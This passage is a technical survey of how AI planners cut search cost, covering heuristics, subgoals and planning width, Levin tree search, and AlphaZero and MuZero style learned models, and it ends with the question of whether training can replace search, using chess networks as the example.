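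Their theorem therefore counts against optimal planning with A*, but not against satisficing planning with heuristics. People hardly ever need a proof that their plan is the best possible, so a general planner loses little by giving up that guarantee. Its plans can, however, be longer than necessary. In the 2000 competition, FF's plans in the scheduling domain were on average 16% longer than the optimum, and 75% longer in the worst case. In the elevator domain of Corrêa and colleagues, the heuristic from DeepSeek R1 led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, whereas FF's never exceeded 800.

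Even so, Gestrin and Seipp's strongest heuristic left almost half of the test problems unsolved after half an hour on each, although any working plan counted as a solution.

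## The view that problems should be broken into subgoals

A heuristic helps a planner choose where to look first, but the planner still has to search the whole way from the start to the goal. Another way to save work is to split the problem into shorter searches using subgoals. A *subgoal* is an intermediate state that an agent reaches on the way to its goal and can plan for separately. For example, someone cooking dinner can first plan how to get the ingredients into the kitchen, and plan the cooking afterwards.

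The running example has ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, which gives 10²⁰ sequences. Suppose the planner knows three states that a good plan passes through, after 5, 10 and 15 steps. It can then split the problem into four five-step problems with 10⁵ sequences each, leaving 4 × 10⁵ sequences to check. A computer that would take 3,200 years to check all 10²⁰ sequences could check these in less than a thousandth of a second.

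Subgoals save time even if the planner has only a rough idea of what they should be. If it has 100 candidates for each of the three, it can search five steps ahead from the start and from each of the 300 candidates, then look for a chain that connects the start to the goal through one candidate for each subgoal. That means searching about 3 × 10⁷ sequences, which takes about 0.03 seconds. Subgoals stop saving time only if the planner has no idea what they should be and must treat every state it reaches as a candidate.

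### Why useful subgoals might exist

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a reason to expect the world to come in parts that a planner can treat separately. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten larger units, so she loses only the unit she is working on when the phone rings. If a call interrupts one step in every hundred, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch and Hora needs about 1,200. Simon thought that evolution favours complex things made of stable parts for the same reason.

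Herbert Simon thought recognisable partial results play the same role in problem solving that stable parts play in the formation of complex systems. *The Architecture of Complexity* gives the example of a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but a burglar can open the safe in about 500 trials if each dial clicks at the right setting.

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions among its parts are weak but not negligible. For example, the host of a dinner party can plan the menu and the seating almost independently, although a guest who needs to sit near the door may affect both. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found the assumption of near decomposability "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the parts can have effects that are hard to predict. In planning, these connections can make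 a good solution to one part spoil another.

### Reusable sequences and levels of abstraction

In *Planning as Search* (1987), Richard Korf analysed how much search an agent saves with subgoals, reusable action sequences and levels of abstraction. Subgoals save most when the agent can achieve them one after another without undoing the earlier ones. The Rubik's cube doesn't allow this. Korf (1985) pointed out that even for the 2×2×2 version, every known method has to disturb pieces already in place.

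His remedy was the *macro-operator*, or macro, a stored sequence of actions that the planner uses as if it were one action. A macro may disturb solved pieces along the way as long as it puts them back by the end. If one corner of the small cube is treated as fixed, the next corner piece can be in any of seven places and three orientations, which makes 21 cases. The pieces after that have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last piece is then already solved. The cube has 3,674,160 positions, the product of these numbers, but the planner can solve all of them with one macro for each case, or 81 in total. It searches for the macros once and then looks them up when it needs them.

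Abstraction means planning in large steps first and filling in the details later. Suppose each step at one level stands for five steps at the level below, with ten choices per step at every level. A plan of 125 actions then takes one search at the top level, five in the middle and 25 at the bottom. Each search covers 10⁵ sequences, so the planner considers 3.1 million sequences in total instead of 10¹²⁵. Doubling the length of the plan roughly doubles the work, whereas without abstraction the work would be squared. Montgomery and Durfee add that if several agents work on the pieces in parallel, the time grows only with the logarithm of the plan's length.

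Knoblock (1994) also describes this reduction from exponential to linear search under certain assumptions. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* concedes that these would be difficult to guarantee in general. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang say that abstraction works best when the planner can fill in the details of every abstract plan without going back to change it, but that real problems often don't meet this condition. For example, a traveller who decides to fly to Lisbon and then finds no seats has to go back and change the abstract plan. Even a small risk per step adds up over a long plan. If the planner has a 90% chance of filling in each abstract step, a plan of five steps works 59% of the time and a plan of 25 steps only 7%.

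### Width

These analyses show how much good subgoals reduce search, but not which problems have them. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) proposed a measure called *width*, which is roughly the number of facts a planner must keep track of at once to reach a goal.

The measure goes with a simple algorithm called IW(k), short for iterated width. A breadth-first search looks at every state one action from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. IW(k) does the same but discards any state that contains no new combination of up to *k* facts. IW(1) keeps a state only if some fact is true in it for the first time in the search, and IW(2) also keeps a state if two facts are true together for the first time. A hundred facts allow more than 10³⁰ states but only 4,950 pairs, so IW(2) keeps about 5,000 states at most.

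Say that block A stands on B, B stands on C, and C stands on the table. A robot hand can move one block at a time, and the goal is to have C on A. The search runs as follows, leaving out moves that return to an earlier state:

| Actions so far | State | New single facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A in the hand, B on C | A in the hand, nothing on B |
| 2 | A on the table, B on C | A on the table |
| 3 | B in the hand, A and C on the table | B in the hand, nothing on C |
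| 4 | All three on the table | B on the table |
| 4 | B on A, C on the table | B on A |
| 5 | A in the hand, B and C on the table | None |
| 5 | C in the hand, A and B on the table | C in the hand |
| 5 | C in the hand, B on A | C in the hand |

IW(1) discards the state with no new facts. Of the last two states, it keeps only the one it happens to generate first, because "C in the hand" is new only once. If it keeps the state with B on A, C can't go on A and the search ends without a plan. IW(2) keeps both states, because only one of them combines "C in the hand" with "nothing on A". One more action from that state reaches the goal.

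A goal has width *k* if *k* is the smallest number that allows a chain of stepping stones, each a combination of at most *k* facts. The first stepping stone must be true at the start. Adding one action to any shortest plan for one stepping stone must give a shortest plan for the next, and every shortest plan for the last must be a shortest plan for the goal. *Computing Planning Width* (Song, Umboh and colleagues, 2026) uses the three blocks to show why a single fact may not be enough. "C in the hand" can't be a stepping stone to "C on A", because one of the shortest ways to pick up C first puts B on A. The stepping stone can instead be the pair "C in the hand, nothing on A".

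Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that IW(k) finds a shortest plan for any goal of width *k* in time exponential only in *k*. They also proved that every single-fact goal has a width of at most 2 in the blocks puzzle, in a parcel delivery domain and in sliding-tile puzzles, however large the problem.

A planner usually can't compute a problem's width beforehand. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether the width is at most a given number is PSPACE-complete, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. The full algorithm, IW, therefore tries IW(1), IW(2) and so on until one solves the problem. The first *k* that works is the problem's *effective width*, which may be lower than its true width but never higher.

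Lipovetzky and Geffner measured how common low width is by taking problems from 37 domains of the planning competitions and splitting each problem with several goals into single-goal problems, 37,921 in all. On average across the domains, 37.0% of these had effective width 1 and 51.3% had effective width 2, about 88% together. In 26 of the domains, none had an effective width above 2. IW solved 34,627 of the problems, while plain breadth-first search solved 8,762. A greedy search with HSP's heuristic solved 34,849, only slightly more than IW, which doesn't use the goal to guide its search.

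More than half of the problems (21,859) came from one easy domain about visiting the cells of a grid, where every goal had effective width 1. IW still solved about 79% of the remaining problems. But in Barman, where a robot mixes cocktails, 91% of the goals had an effective width above 2, as did all the goals in one version of OpenStacks, a scheduling domain.

### One goal after another

Most real problems have several goals, and together these can have a large width even if each is easy. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives the example of a robot that carries packages to a depot one at a time. After seven deliveries, the search can recognise its progress only by tracking seven facts, one for each package delivered, so the width grows with the number of packages.

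Lipovetzky and Geffner's answer was to take the goals one at a time. Their planner SIW, or serialized iterated width, runs IW from the initial state until it reaches a state that achieves one of the goals. It commits to the actions that led there, then runs IW again until it achieves one more goal while keeping the first, and so on. The goals don't need to be ordered in advance, because SIW takes whichever one it reaches first. On 1,150 competition problems with all their goals restored, SIW solved 819, compared with 789 for the greedy search with HSP's heuristic. Its plans averaged 44 actions, compared with 137 for the greedy search.

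This is impressive for a planner with no estimate of distance, but neither planner was among the best of its time. Subgoals and relaxation evidently work well together. Lipovetzky and Geffner also built a stronger planner that combined novelty with a count of the subgoals still to achieve and heuristics from relaxation. It solved 1,070 problems, compared with 1,065 for the leading planner, LAMA, and 909 for FF. A slightly simpler version solved 118 fewer problems without the novelty measure and 55 fewer without the heuristic.

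### Tasks and skills

People who know a domain can also write down how to divide its tasks. A *hierarchical task network* contains methods that replace a task with smaller tasks, until only ordinary actions remain. "Serve a cocktail" might become "fill the shaker", "shake" and "pour", and "fill the shaker" might become a few movements with glasses and dispensers. The planner searches among the methods instead of all sequences of actions.

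Writing these networks takes a lot of work. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021), in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains Using Sketches*, report that a competition version for the cocktail domain has 10 high-level tasks, 11 basic ones and 22 methods. They argue that the strategy usually has to be close to complete, because otherwise searching for a way to break up the tasks easily becomes intractable.

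Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a related idea called an *option*. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an option as a policy together with the states in which the agent may start it and a rule for when it stops. "Walk to the door" is an option that an agent can start anywhere in the room and that stops at the door. If an agent has ten options lasting five steps each, a 20-step plan is a sequence of four options, and there are only 10⁴ such sequences. But the agent may miss plans that its options can't express. If it also keeps the individual actions, it can express every plan, but it has more choices to consider at each step, so the options help only when they lead to a plan early in the search.

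### Bad subgoals and dead ends

The main objection is that someone has to choose the subgoals and their order, and a bad choice can be worse than having no subgoals. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there for good. SIW solved 3 of 30 Sokoban problems, while the greedy search with a heuristic solved 23. SIW commits to each subgoal it reaches, and a box on the nearest marked square may block the others. It checks whether the remaining goals still look possible, but only in a relaxed problem, so a state can pass the check and still be a dead end.

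Drexler and colleagues describe a dead end that would be easy to reach in a real kitchen. Someone has to serve sandwiches to a group of children, some of whom can't eat gluten. Every sandwich served looks like progress, but if they serve whoever is nearest, they may give the gluten-free sandwiches to children who could have eaten any kind, and then have too few left for the children who need them.

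Bonet and Geffner's explanation of low width is a partial answer. They proved that a family of problems has low width if a general policy solves all of them optimally and a planner can follow that policy by tracking only a few facts at a time. For instance, to clear a block in any tower, the agent can keep taking off the top block and putting it on the table. Tracking one fact at a time, such as "this block is in the hand", is enough to follow this policy, so the width is 1. IW then finds the same plan without knowing the policy. On this account, the good subgoals come from the structure of the domain, so nobody has to choose them.

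The structure also has to be visible in the description. *General Policies, Serializations, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2020) gives the example of moving packages one by one between two rooms. The problem's width grows with the number of packages if each one has a name, but it is 2 if the description records only how many are left, with one fact for each possible count. An agent that describes its situation badly may therefore face a much harder problem than it needs to.

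Where the goals themselves are poor subgoals, a person can supply better ones in a *policy sketch*. A sketch is a short list of rules, each of which says that under some condition a certain change counts as progress. It doesn't say how to bring the change about, and IW searches for that. In Bonet and Geffner's delivery example, adding rules gradually replaces search:

| Rules in the sketch | Width with one package | Width with any number |
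|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Unbounded |
| Deliver one more package | 2 | 2 |
| Also: pick up a package | 1 | 1 |
| Also: move closer to the next package or the depot | 0 | 0 |

At width 0, every subgoal is one action away, so the sketch is a policy and the agent no longer needs to search. The rules must not make the agent loop, as "pick up a package" and "put down a package" would. An algorithm called Sieve can check for such loops using only the sketch's rules.

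Drexler and colleagues wrote sketches for seven domains in which SIW does badly. Six rules were enough for the sandwiches, and they amount to serving the allergic children first. With the sketches, the planner solved all 285 test problems, compared with 82 for SIW and 253 for LAMA. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, since LAMA gets no advice about the domain. The sketch for Floortile, the floor-painting domain, even includes a test for whether the problem is still solvable, so people had already worked out how to spot dead ends. The experiment does show how little advice is enough, since the sketch for the cocktail domain has four rules.

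### Learning where to divide a problem

An agent without outside help must find its own subgoals, and it can take them from problems it has already solved. *Case-Based Subgoaling in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2014) describes an agent with a database of such problems. Each solution is stored as a series of subgoals, chosen so that simple hill-climbing can get from one to the next. Given a new problem, the agent looks up the most similar old one and uses its subgoals. Bonet and Geffner also mention methods, published in 2022, that learn sketches of low width from small examples of a domain.

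*Subgoal Search for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski et al., 2021) trained a neural network to propose states a few steps closer to a solution and ran a best-first search over its proposals. This worked on Sokoban, the Rubik's cube and proofs of inequalities. Unlike SIW, this search keeps its other proposals, so it can try another if one subgoal turns out to be bad.

People seem to choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. Carlos Correa, Mark Ho and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In their model, good subgoals keep both the route and the search for it short. They applied the model to all 11,117 possible layouts of eight connected places, then asked 806 people to find their way around 30 of these layouts and to say which places they would use as subgoals. The model fitted the answers better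 than two rival theories of what makes a good subgoal did. The best fit came from the simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, as a bridge or a station does. According to the model, this rule works because such places tend to reduce the computation needed for search.

Working out the best subgoals for a single trip would normally take longer than planning the trip, so it is worthwhile only for someone who will make many trips on the same map. A newcomer to a town has to guess at the bridges that a long-time resident already knows. A map of eight places is also weak evidence about how people find subgoals in a problem as open as organising a conference.

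## The view that experience should guide the search

A longtime resident of a town plans a route across it faster than a newcomer with the same map, even if the resident has never made that trip. Many researchers think this kind of experience is the main thing that makes planning quick.

A planner can learn a policy from experience, which narrows its choices to the few actions worth considering. It can also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of how well things will go from a given state, which lets it stop looking ahead long before it reaches the goal. When nobody has written down the rules, it can learn a world model too. In the running example, a planner with a perfect value estimate would only have to compare ten states at each of the 20 steps, or 200 states in all, instead of 10²⁰ sequences. But learned estimates are never perfect, so it matters how much search an imperfect one saves.

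### How much a policy narrows the search

For policies, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, gave a precise answer. Their algorithm, Levin tree search, adapts a method for searching through programs that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It keeps a list of unfinished action sequences and gives each one the cost

d / π

where d is the number of actions in the sequence and π is the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The algorithm repeatedly takes the sequence with the lowest cost and expands it, which means adding each possible next action. Orseau and colleagues proved that it reaches a goal within d/π expansions, where d and π are those of the cheapest plan.

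The proof begins when the search reaches a plan of cost c. Every sequence expanded by then costs at most c, so each sequence at a tip of the search tree has a length of at most c times its probability. The probabilities of all the tips add up to at most 1, so the lengths of these sequences add up to at most c. Every expanded sequence is the beginning of one of them, so the search has expanded at most c sequences.

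The bound counts a beginning once for every tip that shares it, which is wasteful. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, removed the double counting with a new cost, the sum of 1/π over every stage of the plan. (Hutter is the inventor of AIXI.) In the running example the two bounds come to:

| Probability of each right action | Probability of the whole plan | Expansions, by d/π | Expansions, by the tighter bound |
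|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | 165 | 73 |
| 0.5 | About one in a million | 21 million | 2.1 million |
| 0.1 (no guidance) | One in 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

A policy that gives each right action a probability of 0.9 therefore makes the problem trivial, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 makes it easy for a computer. But the d/π bound still grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With 100 steps, it is about 3.8 million even at a probability of 0.9.

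Orseau and colleagues show that a search can fail if it always expands the most probable sequence first and ignores length. Suppose the first action leads either into an endless corridor or into a region with many branches, with probability ½ each. Every sequence down the corridor keeps its probability of ½, while any sequence two steps into the other region has at most ¼, so the search follows the corridor forever. Expanding the sequence with the lowest d/π (length divided by probability) first prevents this, because that value rises with every step down the corridor.

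If a policy gives a necessary action a probability of zero, the search never finds the plan. Orseau and colleagues address this by mixing in a little of the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability. Suppose a plan needs 20 actions, and the policy gives 19 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other a probability of zero. Mixing in 1% of the uniform policy lowers the d/π bound from infinity to about 175,000.

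One test of Levin tree search used 1,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. A neural network had learned a policy from 3.5 billion steps of practice on other levels. Following that policy once, without search, solved about 670 of the 1,000. Levin tree search with the same policy solved all of them, and so did LAMA, a planner with hand-designed heuristics. On the easiest 998 levels for each method, Levin tree search needed 2.7 million expansions and LAMA 3.1 million, but the last two levels raised Levin tree search's total to 6.6 million. Mixing 1% of the uniform policy into the learned one cut this to 5 million. Levin tree search's plans were shorter, averaging 40 moves compared with LAMA's 52.

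Levin tree search is a poor choice when many plans work but each one is improbable. If half of the 10²⁰ sequences in the running example reached the goal, a planner drawing sequences at random would need two tries on average. Levin tree search with a uniform policy would first go through all the shorter sequences, more than 10¹⁹ of them. Sokoban isn't like that, and drawing 200 sequences per level from the learned policy solved only 881 levels.

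### Restarting the search at clues

The bound grows so fast because the probabilities of all the steps multiply, including those of steps that were clearly right. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis's 2024 algorithm avoids this by *rerooting*. It behaves as if a separate Levin tree search started at every state it reaches, and a rule called the rerooter sets each search's share of the effort. A natural rerooter gives a large share to searches that start at states with a clue that the planner is on the right path, such as a box that has just reached a marked square.

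Suppose the policy in the running example gives each correct action a probability of 0.5, and the planner meets a clue after 5, 10 and 15 steps. By the tighter bound, each stretch of five steps takes at most 63 expansions. The planner divides its effort equally among the start and the three clues, so it needs at most 4 × 63 = 252 expansions, whereas plain Levin tree search might need 2.1 million. With no guidance from the policy, the same calculation gives about 444,000 expansions. That is close to the 4 × 10⁵ sequences for a planner that is given its three subgoals beforehand, although this planner only has to recognise each clue when it gets there.

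False clues use up effort too. If only three of 1,000 clues lie on the way to the goal, the limit rises to about 63,000. With enough false clues the advantage disappears, but Orseau and colleagues give a way to set the shares that keeps the guarantee within a logarithmic factor of the one for plain Levin tree search.

They illustrate the method with a Sokoban level of their own design, which plain Levin tree search is guaranteed to solve within 196 million steps. Rerooting solved it in 1,853 steps. Because the first number is only an upper limit, the real reduction may be smaller than the ratio suggests.

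The theory did not specify how to obtain a rerooter. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) derived one from a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, another from clusters of closely connected states, and a third from both. They compared these with a method that uses a neural network to generate explicit subgoals. One test was BoulderDash, a game in which the agent digs through dirt to collect diamonds and keys. When dirt covered 30% of the level, the subgoal method solved 11 of 10,000 training levels in 278 hours of computing time, while the combined rerooter solved all 10,000 in 16.5 hours. Tuero and colleagues think the subgoal network was using its capacity to reproduce dirt, which fills the picture but is irrelevant to the task. In Sokoban, the combined rerooter made training much more efficient than plain Levin tree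 search did. It helped little on new levels after training, needing 1,736 expansions per level, compared with 1,914 for plain Levin tree search and 1,201 for a variant of A* with a learned heuristic.

### One round of AlphaZero's search

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave DeepMind's program AlphaZero no knowledge of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) beyond the rules. Its trained neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the result (the value). The program uses both in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time.

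In each round, the search starts from the current position and works down the tree, picking the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √(total N) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier rounds that tried it, and c is roughly 1.25. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has hardly examined. Suppose that 100 rounds have gone through the current position, with values on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win):

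| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The search picks B, although A has the better average so far. It then applies the same formula to the opponent's replies, from the opponent's point of view, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds this position, and the network evaluates it. If the value is 0.78 for the player who chose B, the average for B rises from 0.52 to 0.53 and its count from 25 to 26. The search updates the other moves along the path in the same way, and the next round begins. After the last round, the program chooses among the moves according to how often the search tried them.

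AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value estimates come closer to the game's result. The search plays better than the network alone, so training on the search's choices improves the network, and a better network makes the search stronger.

In a 2017 match of 100 games with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none against Stockfish, the computer champion of 2016. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, or about 5 million per move, while Stockfish examined 70 million a second, or about 4 billion per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that in the final evaluation AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. They add that a human grandmaster searches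 only hundreds of moves per decision. The comparison is now dated, because Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020, and some networks play strong chess with no search at all.

AlphaZero did much of its computation before the match. It trained on nearly 3 billion positions, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games. Such training is worthwhile for a planner that will face the same kind of problem repeatedly, but it doesn't help with a one-off problem that resembles nothing in the training.

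AlphaZero's search also suits games better than puzzles. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) point out that it starts each round from the current position, which can make its running time grow with the square of the number of positions. They instead extended Levin tree search with a learned estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Their method did well on Sokoban, sliding tiles and a puzzle from a commercial game, while every other method they tried, including AlphaZero's search, did badly on at least one of the three.

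### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero needs the rules of a game to work out what position follows a move, but a cook or a driver has no such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepMind's next program, MuZero, which learns a model to use in place of the rules. One part of its network turns what the program observes into a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*. Another takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third returns a policy and a value estimate for any hidden state. MuZero runs nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero, but over hidden states instead of board positions.

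To train its model, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, encodes the first observation, and feeds in the next five actions one by one. It compares each predicted reward with the reward received, each predicted value with an estimate based on how the game continued, and each predicted policy with the choices the search made at the time. The training doesn't require the hidden state to show where the pieces are. Similarly, a cook's model could predict whether dinner will be ready by seven without representing the pattern of the steam.

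MuZero equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games, beating the best earlier program on 42 of them. In Go, its model still worked well when the search ran for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 rounds. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may be the reason. The original MuZero treated each action as having one definite result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists successors that handle chance, more complex sets of actions, and learning from recorded data.

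### What a world model should predict

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more general case for ignoring detail in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant, like the exact movement of leaves beside a road, and a model that must predict every pixel uses capacity on these details. LeCun proposed encoding each observation as an abstract representation, training the model to predict the next representation from the current one, and planning by looking for actions whose predicted results best meet the agent's objectives. Higher levels of the model would use coarser representations and look further ahead, and their plans would set subgoals for the levels below. The agent could also train a policy to imitate plans it makes often, so that it no longer had to work them out.

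MuZero also uses an abstract representation, but it learns what to keep from rewards, so it may discard information that a different goal would need. LeCun's model would learn mostly by watching, without rewards, and could then serve many goals. But an encoder can make everything predictable by giving every observation the same representation. Training has to prevent this, and even then the representation may not keep what a planner needs.

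The BoulderDash result supports LeCun's worry about irrelevant detail, but an experiment with MuZero gives it less support. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) also trained MuZero's model to reconstruct its observations. This made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change the program's behaviour much.

A program can also use a world model for practice. In Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer programs, a policy learns from experience simulated by the model and then acts without searching. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to play the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings, without practising in the real game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds in that way, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. Its model can also show its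 predictions as video detailed enough for a person to play inside it, which counts against any strong claim that a useful model must leave out appearances. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its game-playing agent SIMA 2 could improve by practising in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. Other groups use learned models to plan robots' movements.

### Exploiting the model's errors

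Every learned model makes some errors, and a planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 50 points, and the model's estimates are typically off by 10 points in either direction. The highest estimate will be about 82. With only ten plans, it would be about 65. Searching more widely therefore raises the highest estimate without finding a better plan. Errors also accumulate along a plan, because each prediction starts from the one before.

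*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate MuZero's learned model is. The researchers trained 80 copies of MuZero on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions were good a step or two ahead but got worse with distance, and they were least accurate for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. The researchers then let the search explore freely, treating all actions as equally likely and using random continuations in the model instead of the value estimate. This worked to some extent for the pole but failed completely in the other two tasks, where the same free search with the true rules did much better.

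MuZero works despite this because its policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is fairly accurate. He and colleagues confirmed in the pole task that the model's prediction errors were smaller in searches guided by the policy than in unguided ones. Dreamer 4 is similarly penalised during training for straying too far from the behaviour in its recordings. Staying close to familiar behaviour also makes the planner unlikely to discover a good plan very different from anything it has done before. Even with the policy's guidance, search in the learned model did only modestly better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, and no better in Breakout.

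### Whether planning helps more in training or in use

Hamrick and colleagues took MuZero apart to see where its search was useful. They ran it on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies, and switched the search on for some purposes and off for others. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the full program 100%:

| Use of search deeper than one step | Median score |
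|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing what the network should learn | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Afterwards, search was important only in Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum. Looking two steps ahead in training was nearly as good as looking much further, even in Go and Sokoban. Too much search lowered scores. The programs had trained with at most 150 rounds of search per move, and when they used 625, their median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number.

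Errors in the world model explain only part of this. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, scores rose by only about two points in the median. When they also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy recommends it, performance fell sharply. Because the simulator was exact, the cause was the value estimates, which were unreliable for states the program seldom visited. A planner can exploit errors in value estimates as well as errors in a model.

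This is a problem if look-ahead is meant to help an agent handle new situations. Search has no good guide if the policy and value estimate fail in those situations, but if they work, it is unclear why the agent needs a model.

One reply is that the tasks were too easy for the policy. Most of them tested the program on what it had already practiced at length, using a policy that search had helped train. Hamrick and colleagues themselves suspect that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, do not require much planning. The results for Levin tree search also show a way out of the dilemma, because a policy can be too weak to solve a problem alone and still good enough to guide a search. The Sokoban policy of Orseau and colleagues had learned only from the easier levels, about 65% of those used in training, and had never solved a harder one during training. With search, the program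 solved every test level, but it had the exact rules of the game and could always tell when a level was finished.

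## The view that training can replace search

In most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero, it needed search during training but could nearly do without it afterwards. This suggests the more radical idea that an agent could do almost all of its searching during training, store the results in a policy, and then act immediately.

People do something like this with arithmetic. A child first works out seven times eight by adding, and after enough practice knows that it is 56. In the running example, an agent with a perfect policy would use it once for each of the 20 steps and never compare sequences. It would also need no world model while acting, which removes the risk of choosing a bad plan that the model scored too highly. The search still takes a lot of computation, but the agent does it once, during training, and uses the results in every later decision.

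A child can memorise the whole multiplication table, but most planning problems have far too many situations to memorise an answer for each. A policy can replace search only if it also gives good answers in situations that never came up in training.

### Training a policy on search results

Search can supply the answers that a policy learns from. In AlphaZero's training, for example, the network guides a search and learns to copy its choices. Each improvement in the policy lets the next search achieve more with the same amount of computation. Suppose each search looks three moves further ahead than the policy guiding it, and the policy then learns to copy the search perfectly. If the first policy looks no moves ahead, the second search looks six moves ahead and the tenth looks 30, with no more computation than the first. Real networks copy imperfectly, so they gain less. *Where Should RL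 Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning of language models in similar terms. The model searches through possible lines of reasoning by sampling attempts, and training uses feedback on those attempts to change the network.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess program's search a network can store. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, taking a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

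Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. Their program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without working through the opponent's replies.

The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which required several correct moves in a row. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so the network cannot simply have memorised the answers. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because people resign when they are losing, whereas programs play on and exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

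They also held a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela's value network | 2418 | 2858 |
| The transformer | 2299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish, the transformer's teacher | Not tested | 2711 |

Stockfish's lead of 412 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 91% against the transformer. The transformer had therefore learned much of what Stockfish's search finds, but not all of it.

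Some of the program's failures came from choosing each move afresh. The network's only input was the current position, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. When several moves led to a certain win, they all scored close to 100%, so the program might begin one winning line, switch to another, and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all looked like certain wins, so the program still relied on search in those positions.

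Later networks are stronger, but search still improves their play. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input, and trained it on the choices of Leela's search. When they put it into the full Leela program, which uses search, Leela's rating rose by more than 100 points, and it won major tournaments against Stockfish.

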